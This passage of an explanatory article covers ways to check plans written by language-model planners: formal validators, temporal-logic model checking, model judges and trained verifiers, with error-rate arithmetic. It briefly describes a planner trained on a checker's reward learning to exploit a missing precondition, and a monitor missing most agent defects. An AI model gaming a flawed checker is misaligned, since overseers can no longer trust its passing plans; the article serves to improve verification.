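To fix this, they wrote the definition of a valid plan in Isabelle/HOL, a program for checking mathematical proofs. The definition is 50 lines long, compared with 224 in VAL and 163 in INVAL, so it is easier for people to read. They then wrote a validator, which ran about as fast as VAL, and proved that its verdicts always match the definition. The proof covers classical plans without durations, which *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) calls the simplest kind of planning. A person still has to judge whether the 50 lines define "valid" correctly.

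### Rules that cover the whole run

A precondition concerns one action at one moment. "Writes stay off from the copy to the switch" concerns a stretch of time, and *linear temporal logic* (LTL) is a notation for such rules. It adds four operators to ordinary "and", "or" and "not":

| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G *p* | *p* holds now and in every later situation |
| F *p* | *p* holds now or in some later situation |
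| X *p* | *p* holds in the next situation |
| *p* U *q* | *p* holds until *q* does, and *q* does hold at some point |

With an arrow for "if … then", the rule for the database is:

G (a copy exists → (writes are off U the shop is switched))

Whenever a copy exists, writes must stay off until the shop is switched. After the switch, the part in brackets is satisfied immediately, so writes can restart.

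The rule matters only when the table of actions is incomplete. If the table omits the precondition for restarting writes, simulation accepts the flawed plan, but the rule still rejects it because, after step three, a copy exists, writes are on and the shop hasn't switched. The early restart would go undetected only if someone left out both the precondition and the rule.

A *model checker* is a program that tests such rules against a transition system, which consists of a set of states, the possible starting states, the steps between states, and a list of the facts true in each state. A plan with one fixed order produces a single chain of states, so checking it is little more than simulation with extra rules, but searching the states becomes worthwhile when the plan leaves part of the order open.

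Suppose a task decomposition states that restarting and comparing each depend only on the copy, and that switching depends on the comparison. The executor could then choose any of three orders:

- stop, copy, compare, switch, restart
- stop, copy, compare, restart, switch
- stop, copy, restart, compare, switch

With the incomplete table, all three are possible and reach the goal. A simulator that happened to receive the first would accept the decomposition. A model checker checks all three and finds that only the first obeys the rule. It returns a *counterexample*, a run that breaks the rule, such as "stop, copy, restart". An engineer can follow those three steps by hand and see the problem without trusting the model checker.

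As a plan gets longer, the number of possible orders for its steps grows quickly, but the number of states can grow more slowly. Ten steps that can be done in any order can be arranged in 3,628,800 ways. If the situation depends only on which steps are finished, there are 1,024 states to examine. With twenty steps, there are over a million states.

Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, describe how one model checker, NuSMV, can look for counterexamples of a given length *k*. It builds a single logical formula that combines three demands:

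- *s*₀ is a starting state;
- each of the states *s*₁ to *s*ₖ can follow the one before it;
- the run from *s*₀ to *s*ₖ breaks the rule.

A SAT solver then looks for values that make the whole formula true. Any values it finds describe a counterexample. In the database example, it would find nothing for *k* = 2 and "stop, copy, restart" for *k* = 3. Finding nothing up to some length doesn't rule out a longer counterexample, but a five-step plan needs no search beyond five steps.

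An ordinary validator can also handle such rules if another program first builds them into the actions. Mantenoglou and colleagues check plans this way. For the database, the converted table could list "no copy exists, or the shop is switched" as a precondition for restarting. The validator could then test the rule by simulating the plan.

In one example, a robot has to reach a red ball. This takes four actions without further rules, but 14 if the robot must never unlock the green door, must visit the first room, and must get a purple box into the third room at some point after that. In the plan from OpenAI's o3, the robot picked up the box without facing it. In Claude 3.7 Sonnet's plan, it dropped an object in front of a door, where there was no empty space. Simulation catches both mistakes. DeepSeek-R1's plan violated the rule about the box, which a checker can detect only if its specification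 includes that rule.

### Translating from ordinary language

Few users write preconditions or temporal logic. Ramani and colleagues at J.P. Morgan studied whether a language model could do it for them. They used PlanBench, a set of planning tasks, and tested only whether each plan was valid. GPT-4o or GPT-5 translated the situation, actions, goal and plan from ordinary language into a transition system for the model checker NuSMV, and wrote the formula "F goal", which means that the goal is eventually reached. For comparison, the same model also judged the plan directly.

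| Model | Method | Accuracy | Undecided | False accept rate | False reject rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Translation and NuSMV | 95.9% | 6.9% | 0.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5 | Direct judgement | 99.6% | 0% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4o | Translation and NuSMV | 52.1% | 34.6% | 40% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | Direct judgement | 80.4% | 0% | 3% | 32% |

The undecided cases are those in which NuSMV couldn't read what the model had written. The accuracy figures leave them out. If they counted as errors, the formal method would score about 89% with GPT-5 and 34% with GPT-4o. (The two error rates follow from the published precision and recall, and also leave out undecided cases.)

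The formal method did worse with both models, and with GPT-5 it also took about three times as long. Judging these plans was easy for GPT-5, but translating them meant writing a small program in which every fact and effect had to be right. The study used only one prompt, with a single worked example, and ran GPT-5 at low reasoning effort, so a better translator is surely possible.

GPT-5's translation errors mostly make correct plans fail the check. This is expected because a correct plan reaches its goal in the transition system only if the whole translation works, and a single missing effect is enough to make it fail. A flawed plan usually fails in a faulty translation too.

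When GPT-4o translated plans for the model checker NuSMV, NuSMV accepted about 40% of the flawed plans it could decide on, compared with 3% when GPT-4o judged the plans itself. NuSMV can apply its rules perfectly and still give the wrong verdict, because it checks GPT-4o's translation, which may differ from the original plan.

GPT-5's translations also sometimes passed without fully reflecting the original plan. Ramani and colleagues don't explain how, but their method could allow one kind of error. It writes each precondition as a guard, so an action changes the state only if its precondition holds. If nothing records the failed guard, an impossible action has no effect and the run continues.

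In such a translation, the first restart in the plan "stop, copy, restart, compare, switch, restart" does nothing, the second works, and the goal holds at the end, so NuSMV accepts the plan. VAL would reject it at the first restart. The real shop has no guard, so it would start taking orders into the old database as soon as the executor carried out that restart.

The formal method still offers a file of rules that an engineer can read, correct and reuse, while a direct judgement leaves only a verdict and perhaps some reasoning. The same file gives the same verdict on a plan every time. A new translation of the same text might not, so the operator should keep the reviewed version. It also makes sense to translate only the table of actions, have a person check it once, and require the planner to use the table's action names in its plans, so that later plans need no translation.

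The formal method can also do better when the hard part is finding a plan. In *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek v4 Flash wrote specifications for 106 tasks from descriptions that left out the preconditions and effects. A classical planner searched for a plan that met each specification, and a simulator with its own, correct rules then ran the plan. This solved 95 tasks, compared with 79 when the same model reasoned step by step and wrote the plan itself. Some tasks needed hundreds of steps, so leaving the search to a program greatly reduced the reasoning the model had to do.

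In nine of the other 11 tasks, the plan failed in the environment even though the planner had found it valid under the model's specification. A few of these failures may have come from errors in converting the plan into the environment's notation, which another model did correctly about 98% of the time. The rest presumably came from wrong specifications. In one domain, where a robot moves coloured rings between pegs, the models' specifications often left out the rule that the robot can't take a ring from underneath another.

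Those nine failures remained after a model had reviewed the plans; without the reviewer, 28 plans failed in the environment. The reviewer saw the original description and the plan but not the specification, so it could detect a buried ring even when the specification allowed the move. A sound program and a model reviewer can therefore complement each other, since the program follows the rules exactly and the reviewer may detect that a rule is missing.

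### Asking the user to approve the rules

*VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) adds a human check to the translation. GPT-4 extracts rules from a user's request, fits them to templates such as "one thing must happen before another", and writes them in temporal logic. It then turns each rule back into plain English, and the user ticks the ones that are right. A model checker tests the plan against the approved rules and sends any violations back to the planner, which gets three attempts in all.

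Twelve people tried the system on tasks such as cooking a dinner with several dishes. They rated the full version more useful than versions without some of its features. When the researchers removed the step for reviewing rules, five participants gave up after one or two attempts because the system had got their rules wrong and they couldn't correct the errors. One said, "I can't verify that the constraints are 100% correct". The study measured what participants thought of the plans, so it doesn't show how many were valid.

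Approval has a weak point, which is that the user reads the English and the model checker uses the formula. One of the published templates translates "The meatballs cannot be cooked until the ingredients for the meatballs are properly mixed" as:

G (not browning the meatballs U mixing the ingredients)

If "mixing" is true only while someone is mixing, this formula is too strict. The G at the front applies the rule again at every moment, so once the mixing is over, nobody may brown the meatballs until someone mixes the ingredients again. Removing the G fixes this. A user who sees only the English sentence would approve the rule and not know why the system kept rejecting good recipes.

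A model also translates the plan, and the user doesn't review that translation either. If the translator drops a step, the model checker checks the plan without it. Users can also make a rule less strict with a slider, which makes the system test that rule less often. This may suit a preference for morning meetings, but the database rule "writes stay off from the copy to the switch" has to apply every time.

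A system that uses temporal logic may still rely on a model for the verdict. *VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) checks plans for household robots by first having a model translate the task into a temporal-logic formula. A program checks only the formula's syntax. In another call, a model goes through the plan a few actions at a time, using the facts named in the formula as a guide, and decides what to move, remove or add. The system is therefore a model judge by the definitions used here.

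The formula contributed very little. The researchers compared the revised plans with reference plans written for the same tasks. With Claude as the model, the revised plans averaged 9.5 ordering errors, compared with 9.8 without the formula and 16.5 without the model's review. The formula for making tea suggests why. It is "F heat water and F add tea and F serve", which requires all three steps but puts them in no order, so a robot that served the tea before heating the water would satisfy it.

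### Training a planner on the checker's verdict

Since a validator can judge any number of plans without human help, developers can also use it to train a planner. Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) used VAL to train a small model, Qwen3 1.7B, in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*. The model first learned from worked examples in ten planning domains. It then wrote several plans for each task, VAL checked them, and training made plans with higher rewards more likely.

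| VAL's finding | Reward |
|---|---|
| The plan is valid | 1 |
| Every step is possible, but the plan doesn't reach the goal | 0.1 |
| The plan is unreadable or fails in some other way | 0 |
| A precondition doesn't hold | −0.1 |

After one pass through the worked examples, 52% of the model's plans were valid. Training on VAL's verdict raised this to 80% after half a pass, and it was 78% at the end of the pass. Two more passes through the worked examples instead would have raised it to 72%. A version trained for three passes on examples in the standard notation, which the model handled better, reached 83%. Each pass with VAL took about five times as long as a pass through the examples, so although the method needed fewer passes, it didn't save time. It did remove the need to produce a reference answer for every task.

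None of this carried over to two domains outside the training set, where every version of the model scored 0%. The plans were in the correct notation and rarely broke a precondition, but they looped or wandered without reaching the goal. The rewards can't be the main cause, because models that had never trained on VAL's verdict failed in the same way. Belcamino and colleagues caution that they tested only one small model and two new domains.

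Even on familiar tasks, about a fifth of the plans were still invalid after training, so an operator would need to keep running VAL. Training also makes errors in the specification more harmful. The early restart earns −0.1 with the full table of actions, but it earns the full reward of 1 if the table omits the precondition for restarting writes. The planner then learns to restart early because the checker accepts it.

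## Checking a plan with a second language model

A program checker needs machine-readable rules, and for many plans nobody has written any. Suppose the company planning the database move has no table of actions, only a few pages describing how its shop works. Someone could turn those pages into a table, which makes sense if the company moves databases often. For a single move, giving the pages and the plan to a model judge is less work.

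Some requirements also depend on meaning. If the company has promised customers fair warning before the shop stops taking orders, a program can check whether the plan sends a message before writes stop, but not whether "Maintenance tonight" is fair warning. *PerceptTwin* (2026) describes a system that divides the checking of robot plans this way. A simulator returns an error message when an action's precondition doesn't hold. A language model then compares the simulated scene before and after the plan and decides whether the steps fit the task and whether people would want the result.

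### What to show the judge

A judge needs the task, the available tools and the plan. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) gives its judge these three things and forbids it to consider what happened when the agent carried out the plan. A good plan can fail, and a poor one can succeed by luck. An operator who tests a judge on old plans should remove the execution logs first, because the judge won't have them when it checks a new plan. For the database move, the judge also needs the description of the shop and any company rules, such as the rule about keeping old records for thirty days.

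It is less obvious whether the judge should see the planner's reasoning. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, had models judge answers to factual and mathematical questions, with and without the reasoning that had led to each answer. The table shows four judges on one set of 500 factual questions. A small model, Qwen3 8B, had written the answers, and only 23% of them were right. (The rates follow from the published shares of all answers.)

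| Judge | False accept rate, answer only | False accept rate, with reasoning | False reject rate, answer only | False reject rate, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 11% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

The weakest judge accepted nearly every answer when it was shown the reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the reasoning to find errors, but it also rejected far more correct answers than it had without it. When the stronger DeepSeek-V3.1 had written the reasoning, every judge became more likely to approve the answer.

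Tu and colleagues also tested how much the judges relied on smooth writing. They inserted four true but irrelevant sentences, such as one about the Earth's orbit, at the start of the reasoning. GPT-4o's approval rate fell from 49% to 18%, although the answers hadn't changed. When similar sentences came at the end, it fell only to 39%. The judges in these tests had to give a verdict without reasoning first, so a judge that works through a plan may be less affected by such sentences.

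For plans, it seems safest to give the judge the planner's factual assumptions but not its arguments. The planner can list the assumptions separately, for example "the shop uses the old database until the switch", and the judge can look for each one in the description. The list shouldn't include a sentence like "restarting now is safe", because the judge is supposed to reach or reject that conclusion by itself.

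### A procedure for the database plan

Suppose the description of the shop contains these two sentences: "The shop saves each order in one database. Until the switch, this is the old one." The goal is that the shop uses the new database, takes orders, and has lost none. An operator could give the judge the following procedure:

1. Copy the next step of the plan word for word.
2. List what must be true before this step, and quote the sentence in the description that requires it.
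3. Name the earlier step or starting fact that makes it true, or write "none".
4. Write down the situation after the step, including where the shop would save an order placed now and whether that order would reach the new database.
5. Mark the step "pass", "fail" or "can't tell".
6. Repeat this for every step, then compare the final situation with the goal.
7. Accept the plan only if every step and the goal pass. Reject it if anything fails. Otherwise, name the missing fact.

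The overall verdict comes last so that it can depend on the written checks. For the flawed plan, "stop, copy, restart, compare, switch", the judge's notes on the first three steps should look like this:

| Step | Where a new order goes | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop writes | Nowhere, since the shop takes no orders | The step itself | Pass |
| Copy the records | Nowhere | Step 1 stopped writes | Pass |
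| Restart writes | The old database, and never the new one | "Until the switch, this is the old one"; step 2 has already made the copy | Fail |

The fourth instruction matters most here. Whoever writes it has to know that orders can go missing, so the procedure still requires someone who understands the shop.

A judge told only to assess the plan might correctly praise it for stopping writes before copying, keeping the interruption short and comparing the records before switching. It might then accept the plan without checking what happens to an order placed after the third step.

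A judge that is given only the end state also accepts the flawed plan. The flawed plan and the correct one produce the same end state, so the judge cannot tell them apart, however capable it is.

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, measured this effect on completed runs of a simulated customer-service agent. He took correct runs and changed one step in each, for example by issuing a refund without first checking whether the customer was eligible. In 200 of the 300 faulty runs, the agent's final reply stayed exactly the same. A judge based on the language model Qwen2.5 14B received only the customer's request and this reply. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the type of fault, but it flagged the correct runs they came from just as often. When the same model had to check every step, it flagged all 200 faulty runs and none of 100 correct ones.

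Showing the judge every step and telling it to check each one both helped. When Mohammadi showed the judge every step but asked only whether the reply was acceptable, the judge still caught every refund that the agent had issued without the eligibility check or for the wrong amount. But it caught only 6 of the 50 runs in which the agent had looked up the order twice and never read the policy. When told to check each step, it caught all 50.

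A judge that goes through every step can still miss errors elsewhere. In 50 further runs, Mohammadi added one of four invented statements to the reply, such as a claim to have cancelled a subscription. The judge that checked every step found one of the statements each time it appeared, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs. In one of these runs, it confirmed all six steps in order and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. So if a database plan includes a message to customers, the procedure needs a separate instruction to compare each claim in the message with the rest of the plan.

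### When consequences need calculating

A judge can follow sensible criteria and still be wrong about what an action will do. In *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026), a language-model agent responds to faults in a simulated chemical plant. A second call to the same model acts as the judge and reviews each command before it reaches the plant. The judge receives the plant's current readings, the suspected fault, the agent's plan, relevant facts about the equipment and the limits on each command. It decides whether the command addresses the fault, changes the controls in the right direction, stays away from the safety limits and is proportionate. It returns a verdict, a confidence level, a reason, a list of risks and a suggestion.

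Without an agent, the plant shut down in 18 of 20 fault scenarios. With GPT-5 nano as the agent and no check on its commands, it shut down in 9. It shut down in 11 when a second language model judged the commands, and in 5 when a simulator instead calculated the effects of each command over the next 30 minutes. In one scenario, the agent responded to a blocked hydrogen vent by repeatedly reducing the feed and changing the pressure target. The second model let these commands through, and they eventually emptied a tank in another part of the plant, after the original fault had ended.

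The judge did better when the agent acted less often and received clearer feedback. Under those conditions, it reduced GPT-5 nano's shutdowns from 7 to 6 and made no difference for two other models, but shutdowns rose from 13 to 15 for the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B. Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination only once per scenario, so differences of one or two shutdowns could be due to chance. Their simulator also copied the simulated plant exactly, which no simulator can do for a real plant.

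The database plan is easier to judge because the judge only has to follow where an order goes. If the plan depended on whether the copying would finish before the shop reopened at six, the judge should get the result of a calculation or a test run instead of estimating the time itself.

### When the judge isn't sure

If the judge can only accept or reject a plan, it has to guess when the description leaves something out. A third verdict, "can't tell", is useful if the operator decides in advance what to do when the judge gives it.

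Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, tested such a procedure on answers to factual questions. The judge first assesses an answer without outside sources, and its verdict gets an uncertainty score. If the score is low enough, the verdict stands. Otherwise, the system searches the web and the judge tries again with the results. If the score is still too high, the system gives no verdict and marks the answer for a person to review.

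A program sets the limits on uncertainty using answers whose correctness is already known. The operator chooses the highest acceptable share of wrong verdicts, and the program picks limits that accept as many verdicts as possible while keeping a statistical upper bound on that share below the chosen value. For example, if 59 verdicts fall within the limits and all are right, the operator can be 95% confident that the true share of wrong verdicts is below 5%. In one test that permitted 20% wrong verdicts, Qwen3 14B could settle about 45% of the answers without a search.

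The calculation assumes that new cases resemble those in the test set, and it strictly applies only to limits chosen in advance. Trying many limits and keeping the best weakens the guarantee, so Badshah and colleagues also report a stricter version that corrects for this. The calculation counts false accepts and false rejects alike, so for the database move the operator would want a separate bound on false accepts.

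If the judge of the database plan can't determine where the shop saves orders after an early restart, it should get the shop's settings file. If that doesn't settle the question, an engineer should decide. Waiting does little harm here because the old database still works. In the chemical plant, the system sends no new command if the judge rejects four proposals in a row, and most of the faults shut the plant down if nobody acts. When the judge is unsure there, the system needs a better fallback than doing nothing.

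### Judging plans for household robots

In *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents*, Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues (2025) tested prompted judges on sequences of household actions. They took the sequences from 100 recordings in TEACh, a collection in which people steer a simulated robot through chores such as making coffee. The 100 recordings contain 1,408 actions and cover 15 kinds of task. Because people made the errors in these sequences, the errors may differ from those of a language-model planner.

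The researchers labelled the errors by hand. "Remove" marks an action that is unnecessary or contradicts another, such as picking up a remote control while cooking or switching off a microwave that was never on. "Missing" marks a required action that the sequence lacks, such as assembling the sandwich after slicing the bread. A simulator would miss many of these errors. For example, the robot can pick up a remote control and still finish cooking, so detecting that error requires understanding the goal.

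Each judge saw the goal and the list of actions, without images or a simulator. It had to copy every action, explain what the action did and whether the goal needed it, and then list anything missing. *Recall* is the share of the labelled errors that the judge flagged. *Precision* is the share of its flags that were labelled errors. These are the results after one pass:

| Judge | Recall | Precision |
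|---|---|---|
| GPT o4-mini | 80% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 74% | 90% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 74% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 100% |
| Rule-based program | 22% | 71% |

DeepSeek-R1 never raised a false alarm but missed about a third of the errors. o4-mini found more of the errors, but about one in 14 of its flags was wrong.

The researchers counted individual errors, so a recall of 80% means that the judge finds 80% of errors, not that it stops 80% of flawed plans. If a plan has one error, the judge misses it about one time in five. If a plan has three errors and the judge's chances of missing them are unrelated, it misses all three less than 1% of the time. It will then almost certainly reject the plan, but about half the time its criticism will leave out at least one error, so the planner may only partly repair the plan.

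The researchers therefore repeated the process for up to five rounds. In each round, a planner model made the changes the judge had asked for, and the judge examined the new version. They tried each of the four models as judge with each of the four as planner.

| Judge | Recall, one pass | Recall, repeated rounds | Precision, one pass | Precision, repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT o4-mini | 80% | 85–90% | 93% | 80–91% |
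| Gemini 2.5 | 74% | 84–89% | 90% | 96–99% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 74% | 75–81% | 85% | 89–93% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 62–68% | 100% | 98–100% |

Repetition helped Gemini 2.5 most, improving both measures with every planner. With repetition, o4-mini found more errors but also raised more false alarms. DeepSeek-R1 did not improve, so repetition doesn't help a judge that keeps missing the same errors.

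After one round, 62% of the sequences needed no further changes, rising to 89% after two rounds and 96.5% after three. Hariharan and colleagues' conference slides give 99.7% after five. These figures count sequences to which the judge had no more objections, and such sequences can still be wrong. The researchers argue that errors shrink by a steady proportion each round, but they assume that the judge's criticism reduces errors on average, which an operator would want to check.

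The judges had trouble with actions whose purpose became clear only later, such as picking up an object long before using it. In one task, the robot had to set a table. It put one plate on the table and then picked up a second, and the judge told the planner to remove that last action. The list labeled both plates only as "Plate", so the judge would have needed to keep track of which plate was where.

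Hariharan and colleagues acknowledge that their labels involve personal judgment, since people can disagree about whether an action is necessary. The rule-based program's weak result is also little evidence about validators like VAL, which test whether actions are possible rather than whether they are necessary. VAL would accept an unnecessary action, such as the one involving the remote control, and reject an impossible one. An operator may care about only one of these two kinds of error.

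### Training a verifier on damaged plans

A developer can also train a verifier specifically to recognise bad plans. Hao, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *GNNVerifier* that language models judge plans poorly because well-written steps sound correct and many errors lie in the connections between steps. In their example, a plan produces two images, poster.png and chart.png, and sends each to the tool meant for the other. Each step reads well by itself, so a judge has to trace both files through the plan to notice the mistake.

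Their verifier represents the plan as a graph, with a node for each tool use and an arrow for each link between steps. The verifier is a *graph neural network*, a trained program that describes each node with a list of numbers. It updates these numbers three times, using the neighbouring nodes and the links to them, so each node's numbers reflect steps up to three links away.

The network receives the description of each tool, the wording of each step and several facts about each link. One of these is how well the output of tool *u* fits the input of tool *v*:

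compat(*u*, *v*) = |out(*u*) ∩ in(*v*)| / max(|in(*v*)|, 1)

Here out(*u*) is the set of data types that tool *u* produces, and in(*v*) is the set that tool *v* takes. If *u* produces an image and *v* takes an image and text, the value is ½. Another fact about the pair is how often the two tools follow each other in the training plans.

The network returns a score between 0 and 1 for the whole plan. It also estimates the risk that each step uses the wrong tool and the risk that each link between steps is unreliable, for example because a step is missing between the two it connects.

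Training requires flawed plans with the errors marked, which are scarce, so Hao and colleagues make their own. A program takes a correct plan and makes two to four damaged copies. It replaces a tool with another (usually a similar one), deletes one or more steps, or merges several steps into one. It keeps a change only if the neighbouring tools still fit together by type, since a simple program could catch type mismatches. Since the program introduces the errors, nobody has to label them.

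Each copy also gets a target score, exp(−*c*/τ), where *c* measures the damage and τ sets how quickly the score falls. A correct plan has *c* = 0 and a target of 1. With τ = 0.6, damage of 0.3 gives a target of 0.61, and damage of 1.2 gives 0.14. The network first learns to score whole plans and rank the less damaged ones higher. It then learns to locate the damaged steps and links.

If a new plan's score is too low, a language model may make up to three changes at the riskiest places, choosing from a short list of suitable tools. The system keeps the revised plan only if the network gives it a higher score.

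The researchers used four collections of tasks, each with 3,000 training tasks and 500 test tasks. They compared GNNVerifier with self-refinement, in which the planner's model revises its plan without a diagnosis, and with a prompted judge that compares the plan with the request. They also compared it with a program, adapted from Lee and colleagues' VeriPlan, that looks for links between tools that don't fit together. Each method could revise a plan once. The table gives the share of plans that exactly matched the reference plan when GPT-4o wrote each plan in one go.

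| Method | AI models | Multimedia | Daily life | UltraTool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 34.2% | 49.6% | 72.8% | 36.8% |
| Self-refinement | 31.2% | 48.4% | 48.2% | 30.8% |
| Prompted judge | 34.0% | 50.7% | 46.8% | 26.5% |
| Program that checks links | 34.8% | 51.6% | 72.8% | 42.4% |
| GNNVerifier | 43.8% | 58.6% | 78.8% | 42.8% |

Self-refinement lowered the score in all four collections, and the prompted judge lowered it in three. On the daily-life tasks, the self-refined plans still contained nearly all the right tools, but far fewer of the right links. GNNVerifier did best on all four, although on UltraTool it was only 0.4 points ahead of the much simpler program. It added little when the planner had already used a graph network to build the plan. With such a planner and Qwen3 as the language model, it made no difference on two of the four collections.

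The connections between steps matter to GNNVerifier's success. When the researchers replaced the graph network with one that scored steps and links largely in isolation, the result on the AI-model tasks fell to 33.0%, below the score with no revision. Their point about fluent writing has less support, because they did not vary how fluently the plans were written. Tu and colleagues provide better evidence for that point with an experiment in which irrelevant sentences changed the verdicts, although they tested answers to questions, not plans.

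The comparison may also make GNNVerifier look better than it is. A plan counts as wrong if it differs from the reference in any tool or link, even if it would work. GNNVerifier was trained on reference plans from the same collection, so it could have learned patterns specific to them, while the prompted judge had no such examples. The prompted judge also didn't have to write out the situation after each step, although doing so had greatly helped Gemini 1.5 Pro check its own plans. The scores measure only the revised plans, not how often either verifier would accept a flawed plan or reject a correct one.

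### Trained or prompted?

GNNVerifier needs thousands of correct plans and a catalogue of tools with their input and output types. A company that runs the same few dozen tools all day may have both, but a company planning a database migration it does once every ten years doesn't have them for that task. A prompted judge needs only a description of the task to start, although the operator still needs some labelled plans to measure how well the judge works.

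The errors in the training plans also limit what a trained verifier learns. GNNVerifier's training plans contain wrong tools and missing steps. The flawed database plan has all five correct steps but in the wrong order, so a developer would have to add reordered plans to the training set before relying on the verifier to catch an early restart.

New tools are also difficult for the network, which can read their descriptions but has no record of which tools usually come before or after them. When the researchers removed such records for all tools, the share of matching plans fell from 43.8 to 37.2% on the AI-model tasks and from 58.6 to 51.8% on the multimedia tasks. They tested the verifier only on collections it had trained on, so how well it works with unfamiliar tools is unknown. The small planner that Belcamino and colleagues trained failed in new domains and was also sensitive to changes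 of names and notation. Although that planner was a language model that wrote plans rather than a graph network that checked them, its failures are reason enough to test a trained verifier again whenever the tools change. A prompted judge can use a new tool's description immediately if the description is accurate.

Objections from trained verifiers are also harder to dispute. GNNVerifier might give the link between "copy" and "restart" a risk of 0.9, so an engineer would know where to look but not what is wrong. A prompted judge can explain that orders placed after the restart will stay in the old database. Its explanation may be false, as GPT-4's often were when it criticised its own plans. But if the judge has to quote the description for every step, the engineer can check whether the quoted sentence supports the objection.

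## Measuring how often a verifier is wrong

A verifier's error rates depend on which model writes the plans and what the tasks are like, so published figures for other planners can only suggest what to expect. To find out how often a verifier is wrong, the operator has to test it on plans from the planner it will check:

1. Give the planner tasks like the ones it will face in use, and keep every plan it writes.
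2. Find out which plans are correct, without consulting the verifier.
3. Run the verifier on all the plans, with the model version, prompt and information it will have in use.
4. Count the flawed plans it accepts and the correct plans it rejects, each as a share of its own group, and the plans in each group that it leaves undecided.
5. Look again at the plans where verifier and label disagree, and at a random sample of the others, because some labels will be wrong.

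The operator has to label accepted plans as well as rejected ones. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language model that monitored agents handling customers' transactions and recognised only about a fifth of the kinds of defect the agents produced. In one part of the study it flagged nothing, but that did not show that there were no defects.

The most direct way to label a plan is to carry it out in a test copy of the real system. For the database move, this means running the plan on a copy of the shop with simulated customers, then counting the orders that reached the new database. The customers have to keep ordering throughout, because if nobody orders between the early restart and the switch, the flawed plan loses no orders and looks correct. A correct plan can also fail because the executor made a mistake, so someone should check the cause of a failure before labelling the plan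 flawed.

If the rules exist in a fixed notation, a validator is quicker. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues described every task to their agents in ordinary language, kept a formal version hidden from them, and used a program to check 1,800 runs against that version. Where neither method is possible, experts have to decide, preferably several working separately without seeing the verifier's verdict.

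### Two error rates and the undecided plans

Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, shows why the two kinds of error need separate counts. He had language models review 114 computer-chip designs, each in a correct and a faulty version. The models saw one version at a time, with its specification, and couldn't run it. These are four of the twelve models:

| Reviewer | False accept rate | False reject rate |
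|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 13.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% |

GPT-4.1 missed fewer faults than Claude Haiku 5.5, but it also rejected more than half of the correct designs, so an engineer would soon stop reading its objections.

A verifier can also reject a flawed plan for the wrong reason. Llama 3.3 70B called 74% of the faulty designs faulty but identified the actual fault in only 41%. If the planner will use the verifier's objections to repair its plans, the operator should record whether each verdict and each objection was correct.

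Undecided cases can change the result more than either kind of error. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested tools that look for invented references in scientific papers. Their own program left 14% of references undecided. Its false accept rate is 18% if undecided references count as genuine, and 0.8% if they are left out of the calculation.

The right way to count undecided cases depends on what happens to them in use. If an engineer examines every plan that the verifier can't settle, the operator can leave those plans out of the error rates and report their number, which is the engineer's workload. If the executor goes ahead unless the verifier objects, an undecided flawed plan counts as a false accept.

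### What an acceptance is worth

Suppose 90% of a planner's plans are correct, and its verifier accepts 20% of flawed plans and rejects 5% of correct ones. Of 1,000 plans, 900 are correct and 100 are flawed. The verifier accepts 855 of the correct plans and 20 of the flawed ones, for a total of 875, or 87.5%. About 2.3% of the accepted plans are flawed. The verifier rejects the other 125 plans, but 45 of them, or 36%, are correct.

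In general, if *p* is the share of plans that are correct, *a* the false accept rate and *r* the false reject rate, the share of accepted plans that are flawed is

(1 − *p*)*a* / ((1 − *p*)*a* + *p*(1 − *r*))

The same verifier gives very different results with a worse or a better planner:

| Planner is right | Plans accepted | Flawed plans among the accepted | Correct plans among the rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
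| 50% of the time | 57.5% | 17.4% | 5.9% |
| 90% of the time | 87.5% | 2.3% | 36% |
| 99% of the time | 94.3% | 0.2% | 86% |

With the weakest planner, nearly all rejected plans are flawed, but so are about one in six accepted plans. With the best planner, an accepted plan is almost certainly correct, and most rejections are false alarms.

A single accuracy figure doesn't show this. With the best planner, the verifier's verdict is right 94.9% of the time, but a verifier that accepted every plan would be right 99% of the time without catching any faulty plans.

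Test sets often contain far more errors than real work does, which makes a verifier's objections look more reliable than they will be in use. In the main HALLMARK test, more than half of the references were invented. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 91% of the invented references and 15% of the genuine ones, so about seven in eight of its flags were right. If only one reference in a hundred were invented, about one flag in 18 would be right at the same two rates. An operator can apply the two rates from a test to real use if the errors are of the same kind, but has to recalculate the share of flags that are right from how often the planner actually makes errors.

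### How many flawed plans the test needs

A verifier that accepts none of 300 flawed plans may still have a false accept rate above zero. If the true rate is *x*, the chance of seeing no false accepts in 300 attempts is (1 − *x*)³⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when *x* is 0.00994, so at 95% confidence the test rules out only rates above about 1%. If the verifier accepts one of the 300 plans, this upper limit rises to about 1.6%. For tests of other sizes with no false accepts, the limit is about three divided by the number of flawed plans. Gemini 3.8 Flash missed none of Mahmud's 114 faulty designs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.6%.

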